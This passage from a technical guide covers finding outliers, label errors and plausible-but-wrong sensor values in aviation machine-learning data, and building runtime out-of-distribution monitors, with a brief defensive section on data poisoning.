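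The ranking may not carry over to engineering data. *ADBench* includes datasets in which up to 40 per cent of the records count as anomalies. *Bagged Regularized k-Distances for Anomaly Detection* (2023) lists the proportion as 39.9 per cent for a spam dataset and 0.03 per cent for one on email traffic. The anomalies in the spam dataset are correct records of unwanted messages, unlike the false records that a frozen airspeed sensor produces.

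Newer detectors learn what outliers look like from artificial datasets. They are meant to remove the need to choose a method and its settings for each task, which is difficult without labelled outliers. FoMo-0D, the first of these pretrained detectors for tabular data, appeared in 2025 and learned from mixtures of normal distributions. *From Zero to Hero* (Ding, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extends it with OutFormer, which also learns from artificial data with causal links and other dependencies between parameters. OutFormer takes a new dataset as context and scores further records without retraining.

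On *ADBench*, OutFormer had the best average rank of the 12 methods compared, at 4.0. TabPFN-OD, another pretrained model, had 4.7, the kNN score 5.1, LOF 6.0 and isolation forest 8.5. OutFormer's lead was not significant over the kNN score (p = 0.06) or TabPFN-OD (p = 0.12) at the 0.05 threshold Ding and colleagues set, although they say that it significantly outperforms all the other methods on this benchmark. It beat the kNN score on 49 per cent of the datasets and lost to it on 32 per cent. Ding and colleagues also introduce two new benchmarks, with 1,446 datasets in total, and report state-of-the-art results across all three benchmarks.

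Artificial data also carries assumptions about what outliers look like. When Ding and colleagues trained the older FoMo-0D design only on data whose outliers broke the dependencies between parameters, it reached an AUROC of 99 per cent on similar data but 75 per cent on normal mixtures. The same experiments confirm that isolation forest is weak at detecting unusual combinations, as it reached 68 per cent on outliers with broken dependencies, against 85 per cent for the kNN score.

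The most serious limitation of OutFormer for cleaning training data is that Ding and colleagues assume a training set without outliers. Their benchmarks test how well it recognises new outliers when its context is clean, so they don't measure how well it finds outliers when its context is the contaminated dataset itself. For that task, a simple method suited to the expected type of error remains a reasonable choice, and running two methods with different assumptions can reveal more than using one.

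### What automatic removal can delete

All of these methods can flag rare but correct records. Deleting every record that scores above a threshold may therefore remove the only examples of conditions the model has to handle.

To measure how much rare examples can matter, Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70 per cent of the data, and compared those that had seen a particular image with those that had not. From this they estimated how strongly the networks memorised each training image and how much it influenced each test image. The strongly memorised images were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

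About 32 per cent of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation estimate of at least 0.3. Removing them reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random reduced it by about 2.6. The memorised images therefore contributed more to test accuracy than a random group of the same size, even though they included bad examples.

On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a memorised training image clearly improved the result on a test image of the same class. They found 1,015 pairs, involving at most 1,015 of the 50,000 training images. Removing these training images reduced overall accuracy from 76.1 to 73.5 per cent. Accuracy on the 888 test images in these pairs fell from 72.1 to 45.4 per cent. For 774 of these test images, only one training image had a clear influence.

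Feldman and Zhang selected the 888 images because they depended on particular training examples, so some fall in accuracy was expected. Some of the pairs are also near-duplicates, which an aviation dataset should not contain. Still, the result shows that a small loss in average accuracy can hide a large loss on rare cases. It also fits Feldman's earlier theoretical result that useful rare examples can be statistically indistinguishable from useless ones, such as mislabelled images, in which case choosing between them requires information from outside the dataset.

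Developers may not notice the loss if they clean the test data with the same automatic rule. If the rule removes nearly all examples of desert runways from the training and test data, the model never learns to find them, and testing doesn't reveal the failure.

The satellite ozone record of the 1980s is often used as a warning about removing outliers automatically, although the popular version of the story is not quite accurate. In May 1985, Farman and colleagues drew attention to the Antarctic ozone hole with ground-based measurements. NASA had monitored ozone by satellite since the late 1970s, so people wondered why it had not reported the hole first. *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, explains that researchers had told the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range.

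RealClimate (2017), a website on climate science, calls a similar account "mostly true, but not quite". The software put a quality flag on readings below 180 Dobson units, which measure the total amount of ozone above a place, but did not delete them. The limit seemed reasonable because no reading before 1983 had been below 200. NASA scientists say they were already studying the low values in July 1984. NASA later reprocessed the flagged data and confirmed the ground measurements.

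Comparing the satellite readings with a second source could have led analysts to reject them, even though they were correct. According to *Seven years of total ozone from the TOMS instrument*, a report on the quality of the satellite data, the ground station at the South Pole reported unusually high ozone in 1983–84, while the satellite showed very low values. The NASA scientist Bhartia (2018) describes the discovery of the ozone hole as a "Black Swan", a very improbable event with a major effect. Limits based on past observations are least reliable for such events, so it was important that NASA had kept the flagged readings.

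### Deciding on each flagged record

To decide what to do with an outlier, reviewers need to establish whether the record is correct, whether it lies inside the operating domain, and whether that domain is defined correctly.

| Finding | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The record is wrong, but the true value is known | Correct it | A take-off at Mach 3.0 that the original recording shows as Mach 0.30 |
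| The record is wrong and the true value is lost | Remove it from training | An airspeed sensor that froze during the flight |
| The record is correct and inside the domain | Keep it, and collect more like it if the condition is rare | A take-off from one of the few high-altitude airports in the data |
| The record is correct and outside the domain, where the component need not work | Remove it from training, but consider using it to test the detector | A cruise record in a dataset for take-off |
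| The record is correct and outside the domain, but the component must work there | Widen the domain and collect more data | A cargo aircraft taking off at Mach 0.45 |

Kaakai and colleagues' rule that outliers must be kept out of the training data applies only to points outside the operating domain. It does not justify deleting a record just for having a high LOF or isolation score. Developers also should not widen the domain just to keep data, because they would then have to test the component in the added region.

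If only a few records cover a rare condition, keeping them may not be enough. The model might memorise them without learning the condition, and there may be none left for an independent test. Hodge and colleagues note that detection methods applied at this stage can reveal a need for more data or changes to the requirements. They list artificial data as one way to fill gaps, but developers then have to show that it resembles real data closely enough.

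Investigating a flagged error can also reveal errors that no method has flagged. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give an example of twenty readings, all near 7.5 except one of 17.64. On investigation, it turns out that an incorrect instrument setting affected four readings, three of which look normal. Reviewers who delete only the 17.64 leave three errors in the data. Searching for errors that look normal requires other methods, which the next section covers.

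When the cause of an outlier remains unclear, Iglewicz and Hoaglin advise analysts to use it, even if it looks wrong, and to compare results with and without borderline cases. Developers of a learned component can likewise train two models, one with the disputed records and one without. They should compare the models on the conditions those records represent, since the average over all conditions could hide the difference, as it nearly did on CIFAR-100.

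### The record for an assessor

An assessor who sees only the cleaned dataset cannot tell whether developers removed errors or inconvenient cases. Developers should therefore keep the original data unchanged and store each decision separately. The automated tool that Forschungszentrum Jülich describes works in a similar way, changing a quality flag but deleting no data. For each flagged record, the assessor needs:

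- the record's identifier, its original values and any corrected values;
- the method that flagged it, with its version, settings, score and threshold;
- the version of the operating domain in force and any limits that the record broke;
- the decision, the evidence for it, and the name of the reviewer;
- the search for other records with the same cause, and its result;
- the versions of the dataset before and after the change.

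The evidence for each decision matters because the tools cannot supply it. In EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a consortium reports on methods for judging whether aviation datasets are complete and representative. It found none sufficient on its own and describes the results as "fuzzy" and in need of rigorous expert analysis. Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend recording even errors with an obvious explanation, because such errors often recur and a record shows how frequently.

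The assessor also needs to know how much data the developers removed for each operating condition. Suppose they removed 0.5 per cent of all runway images, but 30 per cent of those with snow. The high rate for snow suggests either a camera fault or a rule that treats snow as an error, but the overall rate would not reveal the problem. The developers would have to find the cause before training the model on the remaining images.

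## Finding inliers: wrong data that looks normal

An outlier score depends only on the recorded values, so a wrong record gets the same score as a correct record with the same values. For example, the take-off record in which a scaling error turned 20,000 ft into 2,000 ft looks the same as a real take-off passing through Mach 0.35 at 2,000 ft. If errors have the same distribution as good data, any such score is no better than guessing at identifying errors. Hodge and colleagues list erroneous data and insufficient data among the reasons a model does not adequately cover some regions inside the operating domain.

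To find an inlier, engineers need a second source of information about the same quantity, such as another sensor, a physical law or another person's label. This source is useful only if it is unaffected by the fault that corrupted the record.

### Checking measured values

Many unit and scaling errors multiply a value by a fixed factor. Engineers can look for them by dividing each recorded altitude by an altitude from another source. Most ratios will be close to 1. A cluster near 0.1 suggests a scaling error like the one in the example, and a cluster near 0.3 suggests that someone recorded metres instead of feet. Engineers can also pass known values, such as 20,000 ft, through the data-preparation software and compare the output with the correct result.

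Physical laws link different quantities in the same record. For example, an aircraft's altitude and Mach number determine its calibrated airspeed, which is the airspeed indicator's reading corrected for instrument errors. Mach 0.35 corresponds to about 223 knots at 2,000 ft and 158 knots at 20,000 ft. If the faulty record, with its altitude of 2,000 ft, also contains the original airspeed of 158 knots, its values are inconsistent.

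This check fails if the error occurs before the values are calculated. Aircraft calculate altitude, Mach number and airspeed from the same static pressure, measured through small openings in the fuselage. If something blocks these openings, all three values can be wrong and still satisfy the formula. An altitude from satellite navigation would reveal the fault because it does not depend on air pressure.

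Engineers have to allow for normal differences between sources. Satellite altitude and pressure altitude can differ by 1,000 ft or more because of the weather, so engineers might set a tolerance of 2,000 ft, which would catch the 18,000 ft scaling error but miss a 500 ft offset. If two sensors of the same kind have independent random errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of √(σ₁² + σ₂²). For standard deviations of 30 ft and 40 ft, this is 50 ft, so a tolerance of 150 ft (three standard deviations) would cause few false alarms.

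Provenance records help engineers find errors that affect a whole batch. They list each value's source, including the sensor, the unit, the software version and, for labels, the person who assigned them. If one recorder never shows an altitude above 1,500 ft while others on the same routes reach 15,000 ft, its data probably contains a scaling error, even though each record looks normal on its own. Once engineers find one wrong record, they can also use provenance to find others with the same cause.

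### Repeated labelling

Most labels cannot be checked against a physical law, so the second source is usually another person. How much this helps depends on whether people make different mistakes. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) uses a version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, in which three people labelled each image. A randomly chosen label was wrong for 17.2 per cent of the images, and the majority label for 9.0 per cent. If the mistakes had been independent, two or more people would have mislabelled only 7.9 per cent of the images, so some images evidently mislead several people at once.

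Labellers are also less independent if they see an earlier answer. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured this effect while relabelling four image collections. Showing people a proposed class raised that class's average share of the answers by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in one collection, but the researchers found no such increase for street scenes in another. A statistical correction reduced the effect for kitchen objects to 7.2 points.

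The main finding concerns objects missing from the original labels. People marked every object they could see in three rounds, each adding to the marks from the previous round. Others then drew boxes around the objects, and at least 11 people judged the class of each. The table gives the errors in the original labels as a percentage of the original number of objects. The stricter count includes only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class had an estimated probability of at least 80 per cent.

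| Collection | Missing objects | Missing objects, stricter count | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 8.4% | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 57.4% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 44.1% | 7.3% | 0.7% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.2% |

The high figure for KITTI includes objects in regions that the original labellers had marked as "don't care", but missing objects are more common than wrong classes in every collection. This matters for safety because an unlabelled pedestrian becomes a training example of background. Experts who checked samples of the labels after relabelling found that between 3.8 and 11.6 per cent of visible objects were still unlabelled, depending on the collection.

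### Confident learning

Developers can rarely afford to have several people check every label. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, use a model's predictions to select the labels most likely to be wrong. The second source is then what the model has learned from other examples. The model must not have trained on the example in question, so each part of the data, here a quarter, again needs a model trained on the rest. The algorithm works as follows:

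1. For each class j, compute a threshold t_j, the average predicted probability of j over all examples with label j.
2. For each example, find the classes with a predicted probability at or above their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable one. If there are none, leave the example out of the count.
3. Count the examples with label i that step 2 assigns to class j, and enter the number in row i and column j of a matrix. Entries off the diagonal are suspected label errors.
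4. Scale each row so that it adds up to the number of examples with that label.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runway images, each image is labelled "clear" or "obstructed", and the thresholds are 0.90 for clear and 0.70 for obstructed. If the model assigns a probability of 0.75 for obstructed to an image labelled "clear", the label is a suspected error. At 0.60, the algorithm would not flag the image, although "obstructed" is still the more probable class. The per-class thresholds adjust for a model that is generally more confident about one class than another.

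| Label | Counted as clear | Counted as obstructed | Left out | Clear after scaling | Obstructed after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (800 images) | 684 | 36 | 80 | 760 | 40 |
| Obstructed (200 images) | 9 | 171 | 20 | 10 | 190 |

The algorithm flags 45 labels as suspect and estimates that 50 are wrong. The average error rate of 5 per cent understates the more serious problem, which is obstructed runways labelled "clear". This affects 40 of the estimated 230 images that really show an obstructed runway, or 17 per cent. The reverse mistake affects only 10 of 770 images, or 1.3 per cent. These estimates assume that labels are wrong equally often among the images left out, which may be optimistic because those images are harder to classify.

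Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others. One condition is that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the true class, not on the image. This fails if, for example, labellers overlook most obstacles in haze. The model then learns to classify hazy, obstructed runways as clear, so its predictions agree with the wrong labels and the method does not flag them.

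### How many labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to find suspected label errors in ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. Five people reviewed each suspected error, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. A label generally counted as wrong if fewer than three reviewers agreed with it. Reviewers confirmed 51 per cent of the suspected errors on average. Northcutt et al. therefore estimate that at least 3.3 per cent of labels are wrong on average across the ten datasets, from 0.15 per cent for handwritten digits to 10.1 per cent for quick sketches. Their estimate for the ImageNet validation set, which researchers commonly use for testing, is 5.8 per cent.

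These are minimum figures, since the reviewers saw only suspected errors. For ImageNet, experts also checked 934 images that the algorithm had flagged and 1,000 that it had not. They judged 41 per cent of the flagged images' labels and 16 per cent of the others to be wrong. The algorithm had flagged 11 per cent of all images, so these rates imply that about 19 per cent of ImageNet's labels are wrong and that the algorithm flagged only about a quarter of them. Northcutt and colleagues put the total closer to 20 per cent.

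Much of this depends on what counts as an error. In more than half of the errors among the unflagged images, the experts saw both the labelled object and another one. Excluding these cases lowers the estimate for ImageNet to about 9 per cent. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares two complete relabellings of the same images. One gives an error rate of 11.1 per cent when a label counts as correct if it names any object shown, and the other gives 15.7 per cent under a similar rule. The two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86 per cent of the images.

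Guo also examined 1,892 images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict in the first relabelling, 61 per cent had a wrong label. Only 11 per cent were correctly labelled images of a single object. Developers should keep these images, because they show a real weakness in the models. Reviewing images that every model gets wrong is an efficient way to find label errors, but Guo's figures imply that this group contains only about a fifth of all the label errors. For the rest, at least one classifier's prediction matched the wrong label.

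Wrong labels limit what a test can show. If 1 per cent of the labels in a 3,000-image test are wrong, a perfect model will appear to make about 30 errors, and a model that appears to make none must have reproduced the labellers' mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this when they compared 34 models on ImageNet images that had a wrong label and a clear correction. The large model NASNet ranked first on the original labels but 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Correcting the errors hardly changed the ranking on the whole test set, because these images were a small part of it.

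### The effect on out-of-distribution detectors

Wrong labels can also weaken the detectors meant to protect a system in operation. Many of these detectors compute a score from a trained classifier, so they inherit its faults. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trained 396 classifiers, using three types of neural network and 22 sets of correct or partly wrong labels. They then tested 20 out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods with each classifier on seven collections of unfamiliar images.

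With 9 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUROC fell by over 5 per cent, but the loss depended on the method. One common method treats a low probability for the classifier's predicted class as a warning. With human labelling errors at this rate, its best AUROC fell from 91.3 to 85.2 per cent, while that of the nearest-neighbour (kNN) score, applied to the network's features, fell only from 93.6 to 90.1 per cent.

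Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trace much of the problem to familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. The probability method had a median AUROC of about 50 per cent for separating these images from unfamiliar ones. Only four of the 20 methods reached 60 per cent, and all four used distances or similar comparisons with the training data. This weakness matters more when labels are wrong, because the classifier then makes more errors.

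An alarm for a familiar image that the model gets wrong can still be useful, since the system should not rely on the model for that image. But engineers cannot tell from the alarm whether they need data from new conditions or better labels for the data they have. Distance-based methods do not fully solve this either, because two of the best in the study worked well with one type of network but often did worse than guessing with the other two.

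### Estimating the errors that remain

After a search, developers need to know how many errors they have missed. One way is to plant known errors in a copy of the dataset before the search, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If the reviewers find s of S planted errors and n real ones, the estimated number of real errors still in the data is

n × (S − s)/s

Suppose they find 80 of 100 planted errors and 40 real ones. They found 80 per cent of the planted errors, so the 40 real errors are probably about 80 per cent of a total of 50, and about 10 remain. With only 100 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71 to 87 per cent, so between 6 and 16 real errors could remain. Allowing for chance in the number of real errors found would widen this range.

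The estimate also assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If the reviewers find only half of the real errors, 40 remain instead of 10. Penquitt and colleagues give reason to expect that real errors are harder to find. They tested three published methods for finding label errors, which earlier work had evaluated mainly on artificial errors, and all three struggled with real ones. They got better results from a simpler method that takes the objects a detection model reports but the labels lack, and ranks them by the model's confidence. It still found only 44 per cent of the errors in Cityscapes, and 72 per cent of its suggestions were wrong.

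Developers can make planted errors more realistic by copying the types they have already found, such as unit errors or missed pedestrians. They can then estimate the detection rate for each type. A random sample of unflagged records provides a better check, because it can contain real errors that the search missed. If careful reviewers find no errors in a sample of 300, the error rate among unflagged records is probably below 1 per cent. However, reviewers need a second source to recognise errors in measured values.

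### Plausible but wrong sensor values in operation

A system in operation has to find an inlier quickly, using its on-board sensors. The cross-checks that Kaakai and colleagues recommend for this need at least two sensors. With only two, a disagreement shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. Aircraft often have three, so that computers can reject a reading that differs from the other two.

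The crash of an Airbus A320 off Perpignan, France, in November 2008 shows how such voting can fail. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, which use small vanes to measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. Water that had entered two of them during cleaning froze in flight, and their vanes stuck at similar angles that were normal for cruise. These two sensors outvoted the third, which still worked. The crew later slowed the aircraft at low altitude to check its automatic stall protection, which did not activate because it relied on the stuck sensors. The crew lost control, and all seven people on board died.

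The stuck angle-of-attack readings were within the permitted range. During cruise they were also close to the true value, so comparisons could have revealed little. They became wrong when the aircraft slowed, because a slower aircraft needs a larger angle to stay level. A detector that considered speed and angle together might then have flagged the combination as unusual.

A more direct check uses gyroscopes, which measure pitch inside the aircraft, where water in the vanes cannot affect them. With the wings level and in still air, the angle of attack equals the pitch angle minus the flight-path angle. If an aircraft flies level with its nose 15° up, its angle of attack must be about 15°, so a reading of 4° is wrong even if two vanes give it.

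Shared causes of failure can outweigh the benefit of a third sensor. Suppose that each of three sensors fails independently once in 10,000 flights. Two will then fail on the same flight about 3 times in 100 million flights. If careless cleaning disables two sensors once in a million flights, it is over 30 times as likely as independent failures to make the majority vote unreliable.

### Deliberately poisoned data

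Attackers can also create inliers by adding or altering training data, a practice called data poisoning. They may want to reduce the model's accuracy in general, or to make it fail only when an input contains a particular pattern. An attacker who knows which checks the developers use can choose values that pass them. The attacker can even leave the label correct and make small changes to the image instead. Error seeding gives little indication of how well the checks detect poisoned data, because planted mistakes do not resemble an attack designed to avoid detection.

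Defences that look for unusual groups of training examples can stop many known attacks, but attackers can often adapt to them. Other defences limit the damage without identifying the poisoned records. For example, developers can divide the training data into 50 separate parts, train a model on each, and let the models vote. If each record is assigned to a part based only on its own contents, adding a record can affect only one model. When the vote is 40 to 10, an attacker would need to add at least 15 records to force a tie. Accuracy is usually lower, since each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data. The guarantee is also of little use if the attacker controls the supplier of much of the dataset, so developers still need to know where their data came from.

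## Building a detector for data in operation

Engineers can take weeks to review suspect training data, but a system in operation has to react to a suspect input at once, usually without access to the correct output. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, notes that operators therefore track changes in inputs and predictions instead of the error rate.

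The anomalies a detector can flag depend mainly on what it observes. It can use other sensors or the model's input, internal features or outputs, or it can score the input with a separate model of the data. Dario and colleagues would reserve the term "OOD monitoring" for checks on the input. An alarm based on features or outputs may be caused by unfamiliar data or by the model's errors on familiar data. Checks on sensors and inputs also have the advantage that they can run before the model does.

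### Rules on domain parameters

The simplest detector applies range checks in operation, using sensors other than the one that feeds the model. With the limits a_j and b_j for parameter x_j, the score is

s(x) = max_j max(a_j − x_j, x_j − b_j)

and the detector flags the input when s(x) is above zero. It needs no training data, stores two numbers per parameter and makes two comparisons for each. Engineers can also verify such rules in the same way as conventional software.

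The German Aerospace Center (DLR) built a detector of this kind for an air taxi that must not land while people are on the landing pad. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. A neural network detects people in images from a downward-facing camera. The network's operational design domain covers heights of 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s and camera tilts up to 10° either way. The monitor calculates height above ground by subtracting the terrain elevation on a stored map from the altitude given by satellite navigation. It also checks that the aircraft stays within set boundaries on the airfield, where the background is uniform, because uniformity is hard to measure in the image itself.

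In October 2022 the team tested the system on a small uncrewed aircraft, with mannequins in place of people. Twelve flights produced 6,993 images, and the team labelled 587 of them, chosen at random, by hand. In these images, 74 per cent of the network's detections were correct (its precision), and it found 51 per cent of the labelled objects (its recall). When the team left out images taken outside the limits on height, speed or camera angle, precision rose to 96 per cent and recall to 87 per cent.

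The size of this gain depends on the choice of flights. Six of the twelve were designed to break at least one limit, for instance by flying at 80 m or tilting the camera by 45°, so an operator who rarely leaves the domain would gain much less. Even inside the domain, the network missed 13 per cent of the objects. The monitor was not yet connected to the autopilot, so the test measured the quality of the accepted detections, not landing safety.

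Rules can flag outliers only in the listed parameters. On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. The aircraft flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, so it met all three limits even though the images were badly degraded. Rules also miss a wrong sensor value that falls within the limits.

### Properties of the input

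To find degraded images, a detector has to analyse the images themselves. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, too many for most statistical tests. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, therefore suggests reducing each image to a few meaningful properties. If the properties do not follow the expected distribution, neither do the images. However, the images can deviate from the expected distribution even when their properties follow it, because very different images can share the same properties.

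The DLR monitor calculates four properties, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

- Brightness is the average grey value.
- Saturation is the average strength of colour.
- Entropy measures how widely the grey values are spread. It is −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i, divided by its maximum of 8 bits.
- Edge content is the share of pixels at which a filter for abrupt changes responds strongly.

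For each property u, the team fits a beta distribution to its values in the training images. The density is proportional to u^(a−1)(1 − u)^(b−1), and the constants a and b allow many shapes between 0 and 1. The detector flags an image if a property falls in a range where training images were too rare. Alternatively, it can combine the four properties in a Mahalanobis distance, which also catches unusual combinations. The computer only has to store a few numbers and make a few passes over the pixels.

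Images taken with tape on the lens had similar brightness, saturation and entropy to those from the other flights. This is plausible because blur spreads light between neighbouring pixels, which leaves average brightness unchanged and may alter the mix of grey values only slightly. However, edge content was never above 0.01 with the tape and never below 0.1 without it, so a limit between those values would have separated the images perfectly. The comparison covers one severe fault at one site and does not measure how often the check would miss milder blur. The improvement in precision and recall came from the domain rules, not from this image check.

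Dario and colleagues rebuilt the detector for runway images. It flags an image if any of the four properties is extreme. If the test on each property flags 1 per cent of nominal images, the four tests together can flag up to 4 per cent.

These properties reveal little about an image's content. Randomly rearranging the pixels of a runway image would not change its brightness, saturation or entropy. A Chinese traffic sign photographed in good light would pass all four checks in a car intended for Europe. Conversely, the detector might flag a sharp image of bare concrete because it contains so few edges.

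Preprocessing can also hide a problem. Cima and colleagues point out that software can brighten a dark image to the expected level, but the result may still contain less information than an image taken in good light. The detector should therefore measure brightness before this correction. They also suggest calculating properties separately for each part of the image, which could reveal glare in one corner that barely affects the average for the whole image.

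### The model's internal features

A neural network trained to recognise objects has to respond to what is in the image, so its internal features can reveal more than brightness or edges. Here φ(x) is the output of a late layer, as in the search for outliers in training images. The detector compares φ(x) with the features of the training data, and it needs no extra computation to obtain φ(x) because the model runs anyway.

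*Mahalanobis distance.* *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced this distance for deep features. Engineers calculate the mean feature vector μ_k of each class k and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

s(x) = min_k (φ(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_k)

For ten classes and 512 features, the means and the matrix take up about 1 MB, and a direct calculation needs about 2.6 million multiplications.

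The score assumes that the features of each class form elliptical clouds of the same shape. The 2018 paper offers some support for this, since assigning each image to the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance was as accurate as using the network's own output. With a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, Mahalanobis distance also separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones better than either the ordinary distance to the class means or the network's confidence.

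Giving each class its own covariance matrix would relax the assumption, but it requires much more data. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) found that detection deteriorated sharply on CIFAR-100 when each class had its own matrix, and attributed this to the small number of images per class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix for 512 features, so the formula cannot be applied without a correction.

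*Nearest neighbours.* *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids assumptions about the shape of the data. It scales each feature vector to length 1, z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖, and uses the distance to the kth nearest training vector:

s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

The detector has to keep a feature vector for every training image in memory. With 50,000 images and 512 features, the vectors take up about 100 MB, and comparing a new image with all of them needs about 26 million multiplications. According to the paper, approximate search takes only milliseconds even with billions of images. Since such a search may miss the true neighbours, engineers should set the threshold with the same search that the detector uses in operation. The score also tends to flag rare but correct inputs, as happens in the search for outliers in training data.

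*Box abstraction.* *Outside the Box* (2019) uses ranges instead of distances. Engineers divide the training features of each class into clusters and record the lowest and highest value of every feature in each cluster. The ranges for each cluster form a box, and the detector flags an input whose features lie outside every box. For 512 features, each box requires 1,024 stored numbers and at most 1,024 comparisons per input. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) considered more flexible shapes but used boxes, partly because they need little memory to store and little computation to build and check.

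Like separate ranges for domain parameters, boxes admit combinations that never occurred. Suppose two features always rise together from 0 to 10. A single box accepts (0, 10), although the training data contains nothing like it. Two boxes, one covering 0 to 5 in both features and the other covering 5 to 10, reject it. However, many small boxes also reject more correct inputs. A single bad training example can stretch a box, which is another reason to clean the data first.

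*Outside the Box* tries to detect unfamiliar inputs rather than mistakes on familiar ones. Dario and colleagues shift the focus towards mistakes by building the boxes only from cases in which their runway detector was right. They use the values the network calculates for each runway it reports. If a network misses an object completely, this kind of check has no values to examine, so the system needs another way to recognise a missing detection.

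All three methods fail if the network gives an unfamiliar object the same features as a familiar one. Cima and colleagues show an aircraft detector that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included a type of helicopter with a triangular, cone-like part below the rotor. If the network responds mainly to this shape, the cone's features will be close to those of real helicopters, and a distance score will not flag it. The choice of network also matters, as the experiments with wrong labels showed.

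### The model's outputs

A classifier first calculates one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits f₁ to f_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

The detector that needs the fewest computing resources uses the maximum softmax probability, with s(x) = 1 − max_k p_k. It stores only a threshold and can flag inputs for which the model assigns almost equal probabilities to two classes.

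Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and this discards information. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, propose using the energy instead:

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(f_j)

Without the optional temperature setting, the energy is the negative log of the sum of the exponentiated logits. A higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input. For example, two inputs with logits (2, 0) and (12, 10) have the same maximum softmax probability, 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88, because the logits differ by 2 in both cases. Their energies are −log(e² + e⁰) ≈ −2.1 and −log(e¹² + e¹⁰) ≈ −12.1. A threshold of −5 would flag only the first input, which gave the model little evidence for either class.

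Liu and colleagues give an example from a network trained on CIFAR-10. The network assigned its predicted class a probability of 1.0 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for an image of a house number, which belongs to none of its classes. The energies for the two images were −11.19 and −7.11, respectively.

With the threshold set for a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, energy reduced the average miss rate across six collections of unfamiliar images from 51 to 33 per cent. The average AUROC, which covers all thresholds, rose only from 90.9 to 91.9 per cent. AUROC fell from 88.5 to 85.2 per cent for pictures of textures and from 91.9 to 91.0 per cent for house numbers.

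A detector that uses energy can also accept ambiguous inputs. The logits (12, 12) give an energy of −12.7, lower than in the example above, although the model cannot decide between the two classes. The maximum probability of 0.5 would show this ambiguity.

Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, because training lowers the energy of familiar data. This is at best a tendency, because the usual training loss depends only on the class probabilities, and adding the same number to all logits changes the energy but not those probabilities. The loss therefore doesn't fix the energy of each input. The last layer also discards information. If it turns 512 features into 10 logits, the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting any logit. An unfamiliar input that differs from a familiar one only in these directions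 has the same energy, although a feature distance could reveal it. *FEVER-OOD* (2024) aims to remove vulnerabilities of the energy score.

Engineers can also train the classifier to separate the energies of familiar and unfamiliar data. Liu and colleagues add a penalty when the energy is too high for a familiar image or too low for an image from a large collection of unrelated pictures. This reduced the average miss rate to 3.3 per cent, compared with 8.5 per cent for an earlier method that used the same pictures. The result depends on having suitable examples of unfamiliar data. Engineers also have to repeat the model's tests, because the training changes the model.

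*Ensembles.* Several models trained separately for the same task should agree on familiar inputs and may disagree on others. With M models, p̄ as their average prediction and H as entropy, a common measure of disagreement is

s(x) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

If two models both give an obstructed runway a probability of 0.5, the image is ambiguous to both, but their predictions are identical, so the score is 0. If one gives 0.95 and the other 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but the score is 0.71 bits. For models that estimate a quantity, such as a helicopter's weight, engineers can use the standard deviation of the estimates instead.

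An ensemble of five needs about five times the memory and computation of one model. Cima and colleagues compare this approach to using dissimilar versions of a system. The comparison has limits, because models trained on the same data share its gaps. If the data includes no snow, all five models can make the same mistake with high confidence when they encounter it.

### Separate models of the data

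A separate model can learn what nominal data looks like without learning the task. An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses an input to a few numbers and then tries to restore it. Engineers train it on nominal data and use the reconstruction error as the score:

s(x) = ‖x − dec(enc(x))‖²

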